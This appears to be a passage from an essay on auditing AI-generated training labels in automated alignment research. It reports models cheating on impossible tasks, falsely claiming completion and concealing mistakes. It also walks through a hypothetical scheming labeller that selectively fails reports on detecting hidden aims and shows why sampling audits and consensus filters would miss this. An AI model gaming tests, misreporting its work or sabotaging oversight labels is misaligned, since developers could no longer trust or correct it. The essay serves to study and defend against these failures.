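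Greenblatt's evidence is mostly personal experience, but developers' own tests point in a similar direction. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from tests on programming tasks that cannot be completed. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Most real tasks can be completed, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower.

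A reader who works at an AI company objected that Greenblatt's way of using models brings out this behaviour more than ordinary use does. Greenblatt agrees that his use is unusual, since he often leaves agents to work alone for a long time on very difficult tasks. But a labelling team would use models in the same way. The reader also considered the behaviour less worrying than deliberate deception, because it seems to come from simple habits that developers can detect and measure.

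Greenblatt also acknowledges that he often couldn't tell whether a model was unwilling or unable to do the work. The label is equally bad either way, but the remedy differs. Another reader worried that inability could be more dangerous. Users can see laziness even on fairly easy tasks, but a model that tries hard and fails on a hard problem may convince itself and its reviewers that it succeeded.

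Newer models may already be better. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 around the time of the post and claimed improvements in many of these behaviours. One reader confirmed that it left less work unfinished, but neither claim was about judging conceptual work.

Models tend to admit to skipped work when asked, so a laboratory could have a separate agent ask each member of the team which checks it made, then compare the answers with the record of commands and files. Greenblatt used checklists and separate reviewers, which he adjusted to the specific problem. He estimated that they solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another, but they also slowed the work down.

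### Wrong labels on purpose

A labelling model might also have an aim of its own. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI system scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Suppose the model tries to keep its developers from discovering its objective. Of the 1,000 reports it labels, 10 describe promising methods for detecting hidden objectives. It fails all 10 and grades the other 990 honestly.

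The labels are still 99% correct. But all the labels on reports of this kind are wrong, so the cheap evaluator will probably learn to fail such reports. If the laboratory uses the evaluator to decide which research to pursue, the laboratory will tend to drop the methods that could have exposed the labelling model. A policy trained on the evaluator's scores will learn not to propose those methods.

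Experts could easily miss this in a random audit. If they check 50 of the 1,000 labels, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 10. They would have to check about 260 to raise that chance to 95%. An expert who found a single wrong label among dozens of good ones would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

Checking whether the agents agree would not reveal the problem either. Copies have the same weights, so whatever leads one to fail such a report would probably lead the others to do the same, even if they never communicated. A filter that keeps only unanimous labels, like that of Yang and colleagues, would keep all 10. A laboratory that checked only the labels the agents disagreed on would skip them. A meta-verifier from the same model could confirm faults that do not exist.

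Mixing models within one team is only a partial defence, because some agents have more influence than others. In the earlier example, one agent writes the final score and only one reads the data preparation script. If either is dishonest, the label can be wrong even if the other 49 are honest.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI system mislabelling training data to serve its own aims. Greenblatt does not think the behaviour he saw was intentional sabotage, and participants on both sides of the discussion under his post considered it very unlikely that current models are scheming. The closest evidence raised was Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal their mistakes, but this does not require a long-term aim. A lack of evidence may be less reassuring once models are more capable. One participant guessed that if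 AI systems able to do all AI research were scheming, there would be only a 50% chance of clear proof.

### Why reviewers may miss AI errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that research by AI agents could mislead people even without sabotage. They consider a developer that uses AI agents for alignment research and combines the results into an estimate of how likely its next system is to be scheming. Parts of this work have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For instance, somebody has to decide how well results from a small, safe model apply to a more capable one.

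Researchers can also reach a wrong conclusion by combining sound results. Ten papers might each give evidence that the next system is safe, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the developer might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed. The paper gives four reasons why reviewers could miss more errors in research done by AIs than in research done by humans, and these reasons apply to costly labels to different degrees.

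Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Labels have the same problem if the labelling model learned to write reviews that people found convincing. The laboratory could make this worse by adjusting the team's instructions until its auditors stopped objecting. It could limit the effect by keeping some auditors' verdicts out of that process and using them only as a final test.

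AI systems can make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under test see that it is being tested. An auditor who reads the team's reasoning might overlook something this odd. But a label is only a verdict, so an expert can judge the report independently and compare scores. A large difference would show that something was wrong, even if the expert couldn't identify it.

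Some AI research may depend on arguments that people can't follow. This matters little while the reports that the laboratory labels are at the level of the best human experts, as Carlsmith suggests they should be at first. It would matter more after several rounds of the cycle, when the policy might write reports beyond that level.

AI systems that share weights and training data also tend to make the same errors. This applies most directly to labels, because the same model may judge all 1,000 reports. A mistaken belief about statistics could affect the label on every report that uses a certain method, and the cheap evaluator would learn the mistake as a rule.

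The paper also warns that AI agents can produce more research than people can review carefully. Costly labels are few enough for people to check, but the cheap evaluator later grades millions of reports that nobody reads. A cheap evaluator trained on AI labels is a measure of success designed by AI agents, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that any flaw in such a measure spreads to all the research that agents optimise against it.

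The paper reports no experiments of its own, so it does not show how often reviewers would miss these errors. Its argument is strongest for alignment research, where a mistake may go undetected until it does serious harm. If a report on an ordinary training method is wrong, somebody may try the method and discover that it does not work.

### Checking the labels before training

The most practical response to all of these worries is for the laboratory to audit the labels before training anything on them. A policy keeps producing new outputs during training, but a batch of 1,000 labels stays fixed, and the labelling model cannot change its verdicts in response to the audit. Experts can therefore spend weeks studying the batch, and the laboratory can have newer models judge the same reports later.

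At 20 hours per report, auditing 100 labels this way would take an expert 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The laboratory would therefore want to concentrate on topics where a wrong label would do the most harm, such as methods for detecting hidden aims, and check some of the rest at random. It should not let the labelling model choose which labels to check. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that if an agent picked out the most important papers for people to read, people would have to trust its selection.

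The laboratory can also test the audit by having a team give wrong verdicts, with plausible written reasons, to a few reports on a topic of its choice, and seeing whether the auditors notice. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar exercises in which one side has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and the other side tries to find them with AI help.

The laboratory could also have two teams, each built from a different family of models, label the same 1,000 reports, and then train an evaluator on each set of labels. It could run both evaluators on many more reports and send experts the ones on which the evaluators disagree. If only one team had given failing grades to the reports on detecting hidden aims, the two evaluators would probably disagree about other reports on that subject. Using two teams would double the cost of the labels, and it would not expose errors that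 strong models from different companies share. Such models seem less likely to share a hidden aim, but nobody has tested this.

Reading the labels would not reveal a trait that passes through them subliminally, because each label could look reasonable on its own. Kim and Choi suggest checking for such traits before training by giving copies of the judge opposite dispositions, such as harshness and gentleness, and comparing how they score the student's own writing. In their experiments, this helped predict which traits would not transfer, but it only works for traits that somebody thinks to test.

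All of these checks take time, and the laboratory has to repeat them whenever it refreshes the labels. If it collected new labels throughout training, as Ye and Benton did, it would have to either pause training while its experts audited each batch or train on labels that nobody had checked.
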